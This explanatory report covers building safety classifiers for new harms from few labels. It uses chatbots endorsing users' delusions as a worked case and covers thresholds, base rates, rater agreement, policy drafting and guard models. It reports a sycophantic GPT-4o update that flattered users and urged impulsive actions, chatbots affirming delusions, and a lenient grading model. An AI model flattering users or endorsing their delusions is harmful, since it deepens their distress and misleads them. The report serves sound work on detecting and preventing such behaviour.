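# Building safety classifiers for newly identified harms with few labels

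## Why are labelled examples scarce when a harm is new?

A safety classifier is a model that decides or scores whether a piece of content or an AI system's behaviour falls under a defined harm. Social networks, online shops and advertising businesses run these classifiers on what their users post. AI companies run them on what people type into a chatbot and what it writes back. The policy is the written definition of the harm, which states what counts, what does not, and how borderline cases are decided. A label is a judgment, by a person or a model, of whether one example violates the policy. Examples that violate it are called positives, and the rest are negatives.

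Developers have usually trained safety classifiers on large numbers of labelled examples. In the traditional method, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes it, people curate thousands of safe and unsafe examples by hand, and the classifier learns whatever separates the two groups. The policy itself is not an input, so developers must retrain the classifier when the policy changes. If the harm was first defined last week, they have no labelled examples to train on. OpenAI had reason to emphasize these drawbacks because it was launching a model that takes the policy as an input, but it concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform that model. Collecting those labels takes months, and a company facing a new harm wants a detector within days.

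### A harm that arrived in 2025

Chatbots that confirm their users' delusional beliefs are a recent and well-documented case. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why nobody stopped the release. Staff had discussed sycophancy for a while, and some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy.

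In August 2025, OpenAI admitted in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion, and said it was developing tools to detect distress. By October, according to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI was using its public specification for model behaviour to instruct models to avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that might relate to mental distress. On 10 December, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025), 42 attorneys general wrote to thirteen companies to demand safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings, and asked for commitments by 16 January 2026. By the time of the letter, Anthropic was scoring its Claude models for "encouragement of user delusion".

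*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is a good source for a public definition detailed enough to label from. It draws on the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and defines 28 behaviours of users and chatbots. The definition for this case covers messages in which the assistant explicitly endorses, or shows belief in, ideas that are impossible or extremely implausible "relative to shared reality". It excludes fiction, jokes, hypotheticals and commonly held beliefs such as astrology.

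In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed real conversations of this kind to newer models, and every model they tested still showed some of the behaviours linked to delusion. GPT-5.4 showed these behaviours in 15.6% of its replies, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts, which the team had chosen because they were harmful.

### From a score to a decision

A classifier for this harm takes in a chatbot message, usually with some of the conversation before it, and returns a score. The research tool in the chat-log study is a simple instance. A language model reads the target message and the three before it, along with the definition and some examples, and returns a whole number from 0 to 10. The threshold is the score at which the classifier flags an item, and for endorsing delusions Moore and colleagues set it at seven. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling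 Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, a team at Meta, write the same step with a probability:

flag the item if P(violation | instruction, policy, content) ≥ τ

Here τ is the threshold, a number between 0 and 1. The team uses a labelled validation set to choose a threshold that meets a target for errors, so setting even this one number requires labels. The team decides separately what happens to a flagged item. Anthropic runs a classifier for suicide and self-harm on Claude.ai, and a flag brings up a banner that points the user to helplines. Other systems block the message or send it to a human reviewer.

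Precision is the share of flagged items that are positive, and recall is the share of positives that the classifier flags. Lowering the threshold makes the classifier flag more positives and more negatives, so recall rises and precision usually falls.

Both measures need a truth to compare the flags with, and for something like delusion the truth is the considered opinion of a few people. How far those people agree therefore matters a good deal. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

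κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The observed agreement is p_o, and p_e is the agreement expected if each labeller assigned labels at random, at their own usual rate. Kappa is 1 for full agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. In the chat-log study's check on the delusion definition, the language model and the majority of three human raters agreed on 15 of 20 messages, so p_o is 0.75. The model flagged 12 messages and the human majority flagged 11, so p_e is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.45, or 0.51. Kappa is therefore 0.24 / 0.49, or about 0.49.

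*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025), which discusses unsafe advertisements at Google, gives the usual interpretation that values above 0.8 are exceptionally good and values above 0.4 are generally acceptable. By that standard 0.49 is acceptable, but it is based on twenty messages, and changing one verdict would move it by about 0.1.

### What rarity does to the numbers

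The base rate is the share of all traffic that is positive. At a base rate of 0.1%, a million messages contain 1,000 positives. A classifier with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly flags 1% of negatives, would flag 900 of the positives and 9,990 of the 999,000 negatives. Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged messages would be true positives, a precision of about 8%. To raise precision to 50% at the same recall, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.09%.

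Rarity also makes examples hard to find. A person who labels randomly drawn messages at this base rate finds one positive in a thousand, so finding 200 positives takes about 200,000 labels. Other base rates give the following results when recall and false-positive rate are held fixed.

| Base rate | Precision | Random labels needed to find 200 positives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 400 |
| 10% | 91% | 2,000 |
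| 1% | 48% | 20,000 |
| 0.1% | 8% | 200,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 2,000,000 |

A developer who tests on a half-positive set will see the figure in the top row and may deploy into conditions nearer the bottom.

For the delusion case, 0.1% is a realistic order of magnitude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot might be distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. Anthropic estimates that roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe "reality distortion potential". The severe grade includes fabricated information as well as confirmed delusions, so confirmed delusions alone are presumably rarer. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but that figure measures users' symptoms, not bad replies.

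Both estimates depend on automated detection, which is also error-prone when the harm is rare. Counting every flag from the classifier above as a real case would give a rate of 1.09%, eleven times the true rate. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such figures significantly.

Precision also drops in real data. Across all 28 behaviours in the chat-log study, the tool's precision was 0.66 on messages the language model had picked out as matches, 59% of which human raters judged positive. On randomly drawn messages, 9% of which were positive, its precision was 0.39. The logs came from people who had already come to harm, so ordinary traffic would contain far fewer positives. The tool's false-positive rate on the random messages was about 12%. At that rate, precision would fall below 1% if only 0.1% of messages were positive. The false-positive rate would probably be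 lower in ordinary traffic, which includes many coding questions and other messages that should be easier to rule out.

### How expert labels are made

Liu and colleagues, writing in December 2025, describe how expert labelling works in practice. Policy writers first label a few hundred representative examples, which set the standard. They then train expert reviewers, which takes a couple of months. Trained reviewers produce a few hundred labels a week, but these often need several rounds of review, feedback and correction, and each round adds several weeks. Going from a few hundred seed labels to a few thousand good ones usually takes several months and raises the cost of human labelling at least tenfold.

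Suppose training takes two months, collecting 3,000 labels at 300 a week takes another ten weeks, and two rounds of correction take three weeks each. The whole process would take nearly six months. Random sampling at that pace is too slow for a rare harm, because 300 labels a week at a base rate of 0.1% yield about one positive every three weeks. The Meta team does not specify whether "a few hundred" is the output of one reviewer or a whole group, but even thirty times as many labels would yield only nine positives a week.

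The account describes general practice and gives no data from particular cases. It also appears in a paper arguing for reinforcement learning, a training method that needs only a few hundred examples, and the argument is stronger if labels are scarce. Drawing on nearly two decades of work in the field, Willner (2026) similarly reports in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* that training people to relabel old data after a policy change took weeks or even months. Willner co-founded a company that sells an alternative. Both sources have an interest in showing that labels are slow to obtain, but the durations they give are compatible.

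Crowdworkers are cheaper than experts, but their labels can differ substantially from the experts' labels. Krause and Chang had about 100,000 crowdsourced labels for each of two advertising tasks. Kappa between the crowd and the experts was 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one, compared with 0.81 and 0.78 among the experts themselves.

Delusion may be even harder to label, because experts disagree. The clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies in mental-health conversations for OpenAI agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. That figure is not corrected for chance agreement. If about half the replies were acceptable, it would correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.42 to 0.54.

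### Four costs behind "few labels"

A method that needs "few labels" may reduce any of four kinds of work, and the headline figure usually covers only one.

Writing the definition also requires labels. Moore and colleagues began with 53 candidate behaviours and ended with 28 after three rounds of revision. In each round, they labelled messages by hand, compared the results with a language model's labels, and revised the definitions where the two disagreed. Meta's few hundred seed labels also serve to settle what the policy means.

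Finding positive examples can take longer than any later work with them. The *DelusionEval* team wanted up to 50 stretches of conversation for each of 16 chatbot behaviours. They used automatic filters to pick out candidates from 391,562 messages from people known to have been harmed. Eight researchers still had to read the candidates, and for some behaviours they ran out of suitable ones before reaching 50. Willner had the same problem with requests to an image generator to undress real people. Drafting and refining the policy with a model's help took about an hour, and finding examples took longer.

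Labelling usually means judging examples for training, and the headline figures are counts of those examples. Krause and Chang advertise a reduction from 100,000 training examples to under 500. They used about 400 for their easier task and about 250 for their harder one.

Testing a classifier takes more labels on top of those used for training. The same two tasks needed a further 250 and 150 expert-labelled examples for evaluation, and pairs of experts rated the material. The chat-log study trained no classifier, so it needed no training labels apart from the examples in the prompt. Yet checking its tool took three people's judgments on each of 560 messages, or 1,680 judgments in all, and this covered only 20 messages per behaviour. The researchers did not trust the tool's flags for the most serious categories, so two of them read every message it had marked as expressing suicidal or violent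 thoughts, and kept 69 of 81 and 82 of 133. This check could reveal only false positives. To learn how many positives a classifier misses, someone has to find positives that it did not flag, and a random sample of a thousand messages at a base rate of 0.1% will contain about one positive.

The main ways of building a detector with few human labels save mostly on finding positives and on judging examples for training:

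- Prompting a language model with the written policy, alone (zero-shot) or with a few labelled examples (few-shot), replaces most training labels and puts more weight on the definition.
- Retrieving decided cases, so that a model can compare a new item with earlier rulings, saves the fresh training labels that a change of policy would otherwise require.
- Active learning, in which the current model helps to choose what people label next, saves training labels on uninformative examples and can shorten the search for positives.
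- Fine-tuning an existing model on a small set lowers the number of training labels, because the model already has a general command of language.
- Weak supervision combines several cheap, error-prone rules into one estimated label per example, so people write rules where they would have judged training examples one by one.
- Synthetic data, meaning examples that a model writes, saves on finding positives, while model-assisted labelling saves on judging them for training.

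## How precisely must the harm be defined before labelling begins?

All of these methods start from a written definition, and a vague one makes the labels unreliable whichever method is used. When the definition doesn't settle a case, each labeller relies on their own sense of the harm, so two people can follow the same instructions and give the same chatbot message opposite labels. If the team settles the case later, it has to recheck the labels it has already paid for.

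Disagreement also limits the accuracy that anyone can measure. Suppose each of two labellers departs from the correct verdict on a share e of the examples, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

The 71–77% agreement among OpenAI's clinicians implies that each clinician's error rate, e, is between about 0.13 and 0.18. A classifier that was always right would score only 82–87% against one clinician's labels, and one that scored higher would have learned that clinician's habits. Taking the majority verdict of three labellers cuts an error rate of 15% to about 6%, but triples the cost of labelling. If adding a sentence to the policy would settle the dispute, that is much cheaper.

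### How often clinicians agree

Some researchers doubt that harms in mental health can be defined precisely before labelling begins. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented prompts on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40. The pooled figure was 0.27, so a model that was not told which psychiatrist gave each rating could explain at most about 27% of the variation. Collusion with delusions was among the more disputed risks.

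These figures probably overstate the problem for a yes-or-no label. The ratings typically deviated by only about half a point, and the correlation falls when most replies are of similar quality. But the disagreement was systematic. On the scale for acknowledging an AI's limits, one psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2, and gave high marks only to replies that stated outright that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

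Jafari and colleagues conclude that such differences reflect coherent clinical philosophies and that better measurement will not remove them. They also conclude, rightly, that averaging them produces a standard no psychiatrist holds. In this dispute, however, a policy could specify whether the disclaimer is required, and both psychiatrists could apply the rule even if one thought it mistaken.

Other published figures for agreement between raters vary with the task. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of how chatbots handle users at risk of suicide. In its preliminary data, clinicians choosing among four ratings agreed 36–48% of the time, depending on the question. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026), two trainees in clinical psychology labelled 94 users' messages against four narrow safety checks they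 had helped define. Kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.88, though the highest figure rests on five positives. Kappa was 0.72 for the check against reinforcing harmful behaviour, but that check concerns self-harm and disordered eating.

The closest figure for delusions comes from Moore and colleagues, whose three raters judged whether a chatbot had endorsed one and agreed with a kappa of 0.60 (in a version for more than two labellers). They rated only 20 messages, and they were authors on the study, not a panel of clinicians. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) also reports 0.60, but it used the same annotation method and shares authors with the first study, so it is not independent evidence.

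### Policies of three hundred lines

Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, tested how much a much longer definition helps. Both work at Cisco, which sells safeguards for AI systems. They write a policy for each harm, which they call a constitution. The one for harassment runs to more than 300 lines and includes rulings on neighbouring harms, worked examples, a list of settled edge cases and a setting for how readily to flag when in doubt. The labeller flags a conversation only if it has all three required elements: a real target, hostile personal intent, and targeting behaviour such as threats or sustained abuse.

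Much of this detail comes from disagreements between language models. Models from different vendors use the policy to label a sample of real conversations. Where their labels differ, an AI agent traces the difference to a section of the policy and drafts an edit, which a person accepts, changes or rejects. The models then label the same sample again to check that the edit worked and caused no new problems. Berlin and Swanda treat a disagreement as a sign of a gap in the definition, so they do not settle it by a vote.

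The evaluation covered three harms and six models: GPT-5.4 and its smaller Mini and Nano versions, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, the smaller version of OpenAI's policy-reading model. Four human annotators used the full policies to label 392 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests for testing chatbots. The table shows how many requests per 1,000 had three labellers who did not all agree on what the user intended. Where the labellers are models, they are GPT-5.4, Opus and Gemini.

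| Harm | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

The gap is wide only for non-violent crime, and a single ruling on piracy may explain most of it. The rate of 301 per 1,000 represents 118 of the 392 requests, and about 100 requests resembled a request for help downloading a copyrighted film for free. Three of the four annotators did not flag these, although the policy lists piracy. If the annotator who did flag them was one of the three in the comparison, piracy accounts for most of the human disagreement, and a short briefing might have removed it. Berlin and Swanda accept that better training would probably prevent some errors, but argue that retraining people after every revision costs too much, whereas a model is given the current text each time. They cannot tell whether the models did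 better because they apply rules more consistently or because they are given the whole policy.

The headline result comes from WildChat, a public collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. For each harm, the models labelled 200 conversations that Cisco's existing system had flagged and 1,000 that it had not, once with a one-paragraph definition and once with the full policy. The researchers then weighted the results to reflect how rare the harm is in real traffic. With the full policy, disagreement between GPT-5.4 Mini and Opus about harassing intent fell from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000 conversations, a 57-fold reduction and the largest of 30 comparisons. The smallest, between Gemini and Opus on hateful content, was about 1.5-fold.

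Disagreement may have fallen partly because the models flagged less. The harassment policy instructs labellers to flag only unambiguous cases, and two models that flag almost nothing will seldom disagree. According to the paper, as few as 16 harassment positives remained under the full policy. If those were among the 200 flagged WildChat conversations, which represent 8.8 per 1,000 conversations in real traffic, positives make up only about 0.7 per 1,000. A rate of 0.4 disagreements per 1,000 is still high relative to that number of positives.

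The experiments also suggest that some harms can be defined much more briefly than others. Berlin and Swanda compared the human labels on HarmBench with labels made under six definitions of each harm, four of them published by other organisations. For hate speech, any two sets of labels differed on only 3–20 requests per 1,000. For non-violent crime the range was 209–587, because a paragraph is too short to specify which offences count. Endorsement of delusions is probably closer to non-violent crime, since it covers beliefs as varied as failed physics theories and messages from the dead.

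The useful length of a policy also depends on its reader. Even with the full policy, GPT-5.4 Nano disagreed with Opus about harassing intent in 5.9 of every 1,000 conversations. Across the study, Nano over-flagged in 93% of their disagreements, matching harmful keywords and missing the exclusions that followed them. Berlin and Swanda think human annotators have similar difficulty, because nobody can hold hundreds of lines in mind for every category at once.

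### Separate labels for intent and content

Some disagreements arise because a single label covers two questions. Berlin and Swanda therefore give each conversation two labels per harm. The intent label is positive if someone attempts to cause or obtain harm, and the content label is positive if harmful material appears in the conversation. For example, a user who asks for a defamatory message about a coworker shows harassing intent even if the chatbot refuses. A summary of a public forum thread may reproduce abuse of a real person even though the user who asked for it showed no harassing intent.

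Different combinations of harmful intent and harmful content call for different responses. If only intent is present, somebody probed the system and it refused. If only content is present, harmful material entered through an innocent request, perhaps from a retrieved document. If both are present, the safeguards have probably failed. A consumer chatbot might block only on content, while a company's security team might log all harmful intent.

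Intent is a poor basis for labelling delusions, because a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts is not trying to obtain anything harmful. Labels should instead separate the user's belief from the chatbot's endorsement of it, as Moore and colleagues do. A detector for endorsement should then not flag a conversation in which the user voices a delusion and the chatbot disputes it.

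### Binocular labelling

A team can also find gaps in a policy by rewording it. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, call their version of this binocular labelling. The two lead authors are at Zentropi, a company that sells content-labelling tools, and they needed unambiguous policies to train a small model that follows whatever policy it receives. The procedure runs as follows:

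1. The team writes a policy by hand, with a definition, inclusions, exclusions and borderline examples.
2. A language model rewrites the policy in different words, keeping its meaning, and a person tidies the result.
3. An automated labelling tool built on GPT-4 labels the same examples twice, once with each version.
4. The team sets aside every example whose two labels match. It reads only the mismatches, and keeps whichever label is more faithful to the original policy.
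5. The team revises the original policy to remove the ambiguities it has found, and returns to step 2.
6. The loop ends when the F1 score between the two sets of labels exceeds 0.9. People then correct the remaining discrepancies.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with one set of labels standing in for the truth. If both versions flag a examples and only one of them flags another b, then

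F1 = 2a / (2a + b)

Suppose each version flags 100 of 1,000 examples, and 90 of those are the same. Then a, the number both flag, is 90, b, the number only one flags, is 20, and F1 is 0.9. The team reads the 20 disagreements and skips the other 980 examples. Plain agreement would be 98%, mostly because neither version flags 890 of the examples. F1 excludes those, so it is a stricter test for a rare harm. If GPT-5.4 Mini and Opus each flagged about 0.7 conversations per 1,000 for harassing intent and disagreed on 0.4 per 1,000, their F1 would be only about 0.7.

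Chakrabarti and colleagues report that the method saved a great deal of time, but they give no hours or counts. In one place they describe the 0.9 standard as agreement among people, but the loop compares one tool with itself, so it measures how sensitive that tool's labels are to wording. People reading the same policy might still disagree.

Wording matters in practice. Lyu and colleagues revised the specification of their mental-health safeguard and reran it on 500 health-related prompts that most of a panel of safety models had judged harmless. The safeguard blocked the reply in 16% of cases, up from 6%, an increase of 50 cases. The changed rules accounted for a net 6 of these, and the rest came from rewording the prompt that a model uses to extract facts from the conversation.

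### Labellers who agree and are wrong

Consistent labels can still be wrong, because labellers who make the same mistake agree. If two models each independently mislabel 10% of examples, they disagree on 18% of them, but if they mislabel the same 10%, a search for disagreements finds none of the errors. Berlin and Swanda therefore insist on models from several vendors. They concede that models of the same generation may still share biases, and that the method may miss rare edge cases. Binocular labelling is more prone to shared errors, because the same tool produces both labels and nobody reviews the examples where they match.

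Cisco's first harassment policy, which excluded political criticism of public figures, shows that a clear rule can produce bad results. Against the human labels on HarmBench, it scored an F1 of 0.47 and missed 65% of the positives. Of the 26 requests it missed, 17 asked for invented defamatory material about named politicians, and all four annotators had labelled 23 of the 26 as harassment. Several rounds of revision raised F1 to 0.65, but the policy still missed 48% of the positives. Berlin and Swanda respond that people must decide what a category should mean, and that a reviewer checks every edit. That is reasonable, but the reviewer mainly sees cases on which the models differ.

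An automated judge can also be consistently lenient. In the preliminary VERA-MH data, the model that graded chatbots gave its top rating 88% of the time, while clinicians gave it 46% of the time. The leniency was discovered because the clinicians had rated the same conversations. A later validation of the same test, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), reports a reliability of 0.81 between a GPT-4o judge and the clinicians' consensus, so the leniency was probably correctable.

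A team that pursues agreement may also drop the hard cases from its definition. Chakrabarti and colleagues avoided any criterion that depends on whether a claim is true or what its author intended, and they accept that highly subjective categories may never reach 0.9. They argue that this limit may be useful because it forces policy writers to spell out criteria instead of relying on shared judgment. They add that whether a ruling is wise is "immaterial" to the training process, which is right when the goal is to teach a model to follow any policy. But a company that needs to detect endorsed delusions cannot avoid such criteria, because its definition depends on whether a claim is plausible and whether the speaker means it.

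Long policies also leave some of these cases open. Under the full policies, the three largest models still had 191 disagreements on WildChat. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample by hand and found that most were ambiguous. In these cases, each model cited a real provision of the same document, and a person could choose between their answers only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user.

### A first policy for endorsed delusions

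Willner and Chakrabarti (2024), in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, recommend defining key terms separately, splitting broad categories, and putting exclusions before inclusions, because most content falls outside any given category. This is practitioners' advice from the time of GPT-4, without measurements behind it, but it gives a sensible layout. A first draft, adapted from the definition by Moore and colleagues, might read:

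- Label one chatbot message, using the three messages before it as context.
- A delusional claim is physically or logically impossible, or extremely implausible given what is publicly known.
- Do not flag fiction, role-play, jokes or hypotheticals. Do not flag common religious beliefs or astrology. Do not flag sympathy for the user's feelings that stops short of accepting the claim.
- Flag a message in which the chatbot states, or shows that it believes, that a delusional claim is true.

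OpenAI has published a reply that is a useful negative example. The user is frightened and believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model acknowledges the fear and that what the user saw may feel unexplained, but tells them plainly that no aircraft can do this. The reply falls under the definition's exclusion for sympathy.

Suppose a user has spent weeks writing a screenplay with the chatbot, and one evening asks whether the heroine is real. The chatbot answers in her voice that she is, and that she has been waiting. One labeller applies the exclusion for role-play, while another flags the reply as a sincere answer to a sincere question. In a similar real case, a participant in the chat-log study began by generating fiction and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of a character. The researchers needed many rounds of revision before their tool could separate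 role-play from sincere statements. The draft should therefore say that the exclusion for fiction ends once the user steps outside the story to ask whether it is true or to assert that it is. Labellers also need to see more of the conversation, since three earlier messages may not show where the story stopped, but reading whole conversations makes each label more expensive.

In another conversation, a user claims to have built an engine that needs no fuel and reports that the first test failed. The chatbot replies that the failure does not count against the design and proposes the next stage of verification. It never says that the engine works, so labellers disagree about whether the reply is ordinary encouragement or endorsement. Moore and colleagues have a separate category for explaining away contrary evidence, which leaves open whether such a message also counts as endorsing a delusion.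 The company could flag encouragement or advice that makes sense only if the claim is true, but not help with a test that could prove it false. It could reasonably decide the other way, but it should decide before it pays for labels.

Rewording the policy would expose other weak points. If "extremely implausible given what is publicly known" became "contrary to what most people accept", a labelling tool might start to flag the beliefs of small religious movements, and the changed labels would show that the policy needs a rule for such beliefs. If the tool flagged them under both wordings, comparing the labels would not reveal the problem, so someone should also read a sample of the examples whose labels match.

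The company can begin labelling before its definition runs to 300 lines, but it needs to treat the first batch of labels as a test of that definition. The batch needs to contain likely borderline cases, judged by several people and by models from different vendors. Buying labels in larger quantities can wait until rewording the definition would no longer settle the remaining disagreements. Some disagreements will remain. After three rounds of revision, the raters in the chat-log study were unanimous on only 14 of the 20 messages they checked for endorsed delusions.

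## How well can a model classify from a written policy and a few examples?

Once the company has a draft policy for endorsed delusions, it can build a working classifier the same afternoon by pasting the policy into a prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains the policy, the item to judge and an instruction on how to answer. A few-shot prompt adds labelled examples, usually between the policy and the item. Neither method changes the model, so a revised policy takes effect with the next message.

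Published accuracy figures for classifiers that work from a written policy and a few examples vary widely, depending heavily on how many rules the model has to apply at once and whether its developers trained it on similar rules.

### From a prompt to a score

Suppose the prompt asks for a 1 if the chatbot's message violates the policy and a 0 if it does not. Before it answers, a language model computes a number, known as a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The developer takes the logits for "1" and "0", written z₁ and z₀, and converts them into a score:

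P(violation) = e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₀)

With logits of 2.0 and 0.5, the score is 0.82. Chakrabarti and colleagues built their policy-reading model, CoPE, to output just this one token.

To set a threshold, the developer scores a set of labelled examples. If it has 40 positives and wants a recall of 90%, it ranks them by score, puts the threshold at the 36th, and counts how many negatives score above that point. For a rare harm, this count may be too small to estimate the false-positive rate reliably. At a base rate of 0.1%, 50% precision would require a false-positive rate of 0.09%, or about one false positive in a thousand labelled negatives.

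It is tempting to skip this step and flag everything above 0.5, but the scores are often poor guides to how likely the model is to be right. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UniGuard*, measured this for several guard models, which are language models trained specifically to detect safety violations. They used the expected calibration error. It groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

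ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. DynaGuard-4B, a guard model for user-written rules, had an error of 19 percentage points on DynaBench, the test set published with it, and 46 points on PolicyGuardBench, which covers different policies. A threshold that worked for one policy could therefore work badly for another.

Contextual calibration corrects a model's bias without labels. The developer runs the prompt on an input with no content and subtracts any lean towards "1" or "0" from later predictions. With this method, the small guard model that Pham and colleagues trained had a calibration error of 19 points on PolicyGuardBench, compared with 38 when they left calibration out of the training. The error was 21 with temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant fitted to labelled examples.

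A well-calibrated score is accurate only for the mix of positives and negatives the developer calibrated it on. If half the items in that set are positive, a score of 0.9 means the odds that an item is positive are 9 to 1. If only 0.1% of items are positive, the starting odds are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1, so the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%.

Some models do not provide a usable probability. Pham and colleagues could not compute calibration errors for GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the commercial interfaces did not return token probabilities. With reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, the answer token tends to have a probability near 0 or 1 because the model has already reached its verdict in the reasoning. The developer can instead request a rating, like the 0-to-10 scale in the chat-log study, or run the prompt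 several times and use the share of runs that flag the item. A 0-to-10 rating has only eleven possible scores, so it allows much coarser control of the threshold than a probability does.

### Models trained to read policies

Meta's *Harmful content can evolve quickly* (2021) describes Few-Shot Learner, a system in use by late 2021 that could classify posts from a policy description alone, from a description with fewer than 50 examples, or with light fine-tuning. The system appended the label to each post as a sentence, such as "This is hate speech", and checked whether the post implied it. Meta reported that the system could act on new kinds of content within weeks. One early use was to find posts that discouraged COVID-19 vaccination through insinuation, such as "Vaccine or DNA changer?"

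Meta's system needed few labelled examples of a new harm because Meta had first trained it on a large amount of violating and borderline content that its staff had labelled for older harms over several years. Meta gave no precision or recall for the new harms, and conceded that a model able to read dozens of pages of policy and enforce them was a long way off.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, comes much closer to that. It writes out its reasoning about the policy before giving a verdict. OpenAI first developed the method for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, using reinforcement learning that rewarded the model when its verdicts on items under written policies matched those of human experts. OpenAI does not disclose how many expert judgments this took. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced ready-made policies for protecting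 teenagers, written as prompts for the model.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives the following results. In the multi-policy test, the model received several policies at once, and an item counted as correct only if the model classified it correctly under every policy. The other two columns give F1 on public test sets.

| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat |
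|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before policy training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The 46.3% accuracy understates how well the model applies each policy, because an item counts as correct only if the model is right on every policy. OpenAI does not give the number of policies per item, but if there were ten and the errors were independent, the model would be right about 93% of the time on each. With five policies, it would be right about 86% of the time. The policy training added 14 points to multi-policy accuracy but only about 2.5 points to F1 on each public set, so for a company with a single policy, a good general model may do nearly as well as one trained for the task. OpenAI suggests that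 training a dedicated classifier may still be worth the time for more complex risks.

### Training on contradictory policies

A model trained on a lot of text about hate speech can label most hate speech correctly without using the policy. This makes it hard to tell whether the model is following the policy, and relying on prior knowledge becomes a problem when the policy differs from the usual view. Chakrabarti and colleagues tried to prevent this reliance when they trained CoPE, a 9-billion-parameter model built on Google's Gemma 2. They wrote five policies for each of seven harms, from very permissive to very strict. In some areas they also wrote three to five minor variations of each policy, for instance by dropping one protected group from the list. They then labelled the same content under all the variations.

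The same post might be labeled positive under a policy that bans demeaning remarks and negative under one that bans only threats. Because the labels differ, the model can get both right only by using the policy text. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a related method for text and images, in which the training data include altered policies with labels changed to match.

| Test | CoPE precision | CoPE recall | CoPE F1 | GPT-4o F1 |
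|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 89% | 93% | 91% | 87% |
| Toxic speech | 93% | 87% | 90% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 96% | 83% | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 83% | 93% | 88% | 88% |
| Harassment | 69% | 78% | 73% | 30% |
| Hate speech, outside test set (Ethos) | 80% | 88% | 84% | 84% |

CoPE matched or beat GPT-4o, a much larger model, in every row, although GPT-4o was already old by 2026. On harassment, GPT-4o had a precision of 100% and a recall of 17%, so its definition of harassment was probably much narrower than the one used for the labels. Chakrabarti and colleagues cannot tell whether CoPE's weak result on harassment comes from inconsistent data or from the difficulty of the category. Cisco's researchers also struggled with harassment.

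Two features of the test favour CoPE. The team labelled its internal test sets the same way as the training data, so CoPE may have learned the labelling tool's habits. Its four-point lead over GPT-4o on hate speech disappeared on Ethos, which other researchers labelled. The test policies were also variations held back at random from the same seven harm areas, so a test policy on hate speech would usually fall somewhere between the permissive and strict versions that CoPE had already seen. The results show that CoPE can follow new rules about familiar harms. They are much weaker evidence about a new harm, and weaker still about endorsed delusions, because the team left out any policy that depends on whether a claim is true.

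### When the policy changes

A direct way to test whether a model follows the policy is to change the policy's rules while keeping the item fixed. The most controlled of these tests use images.

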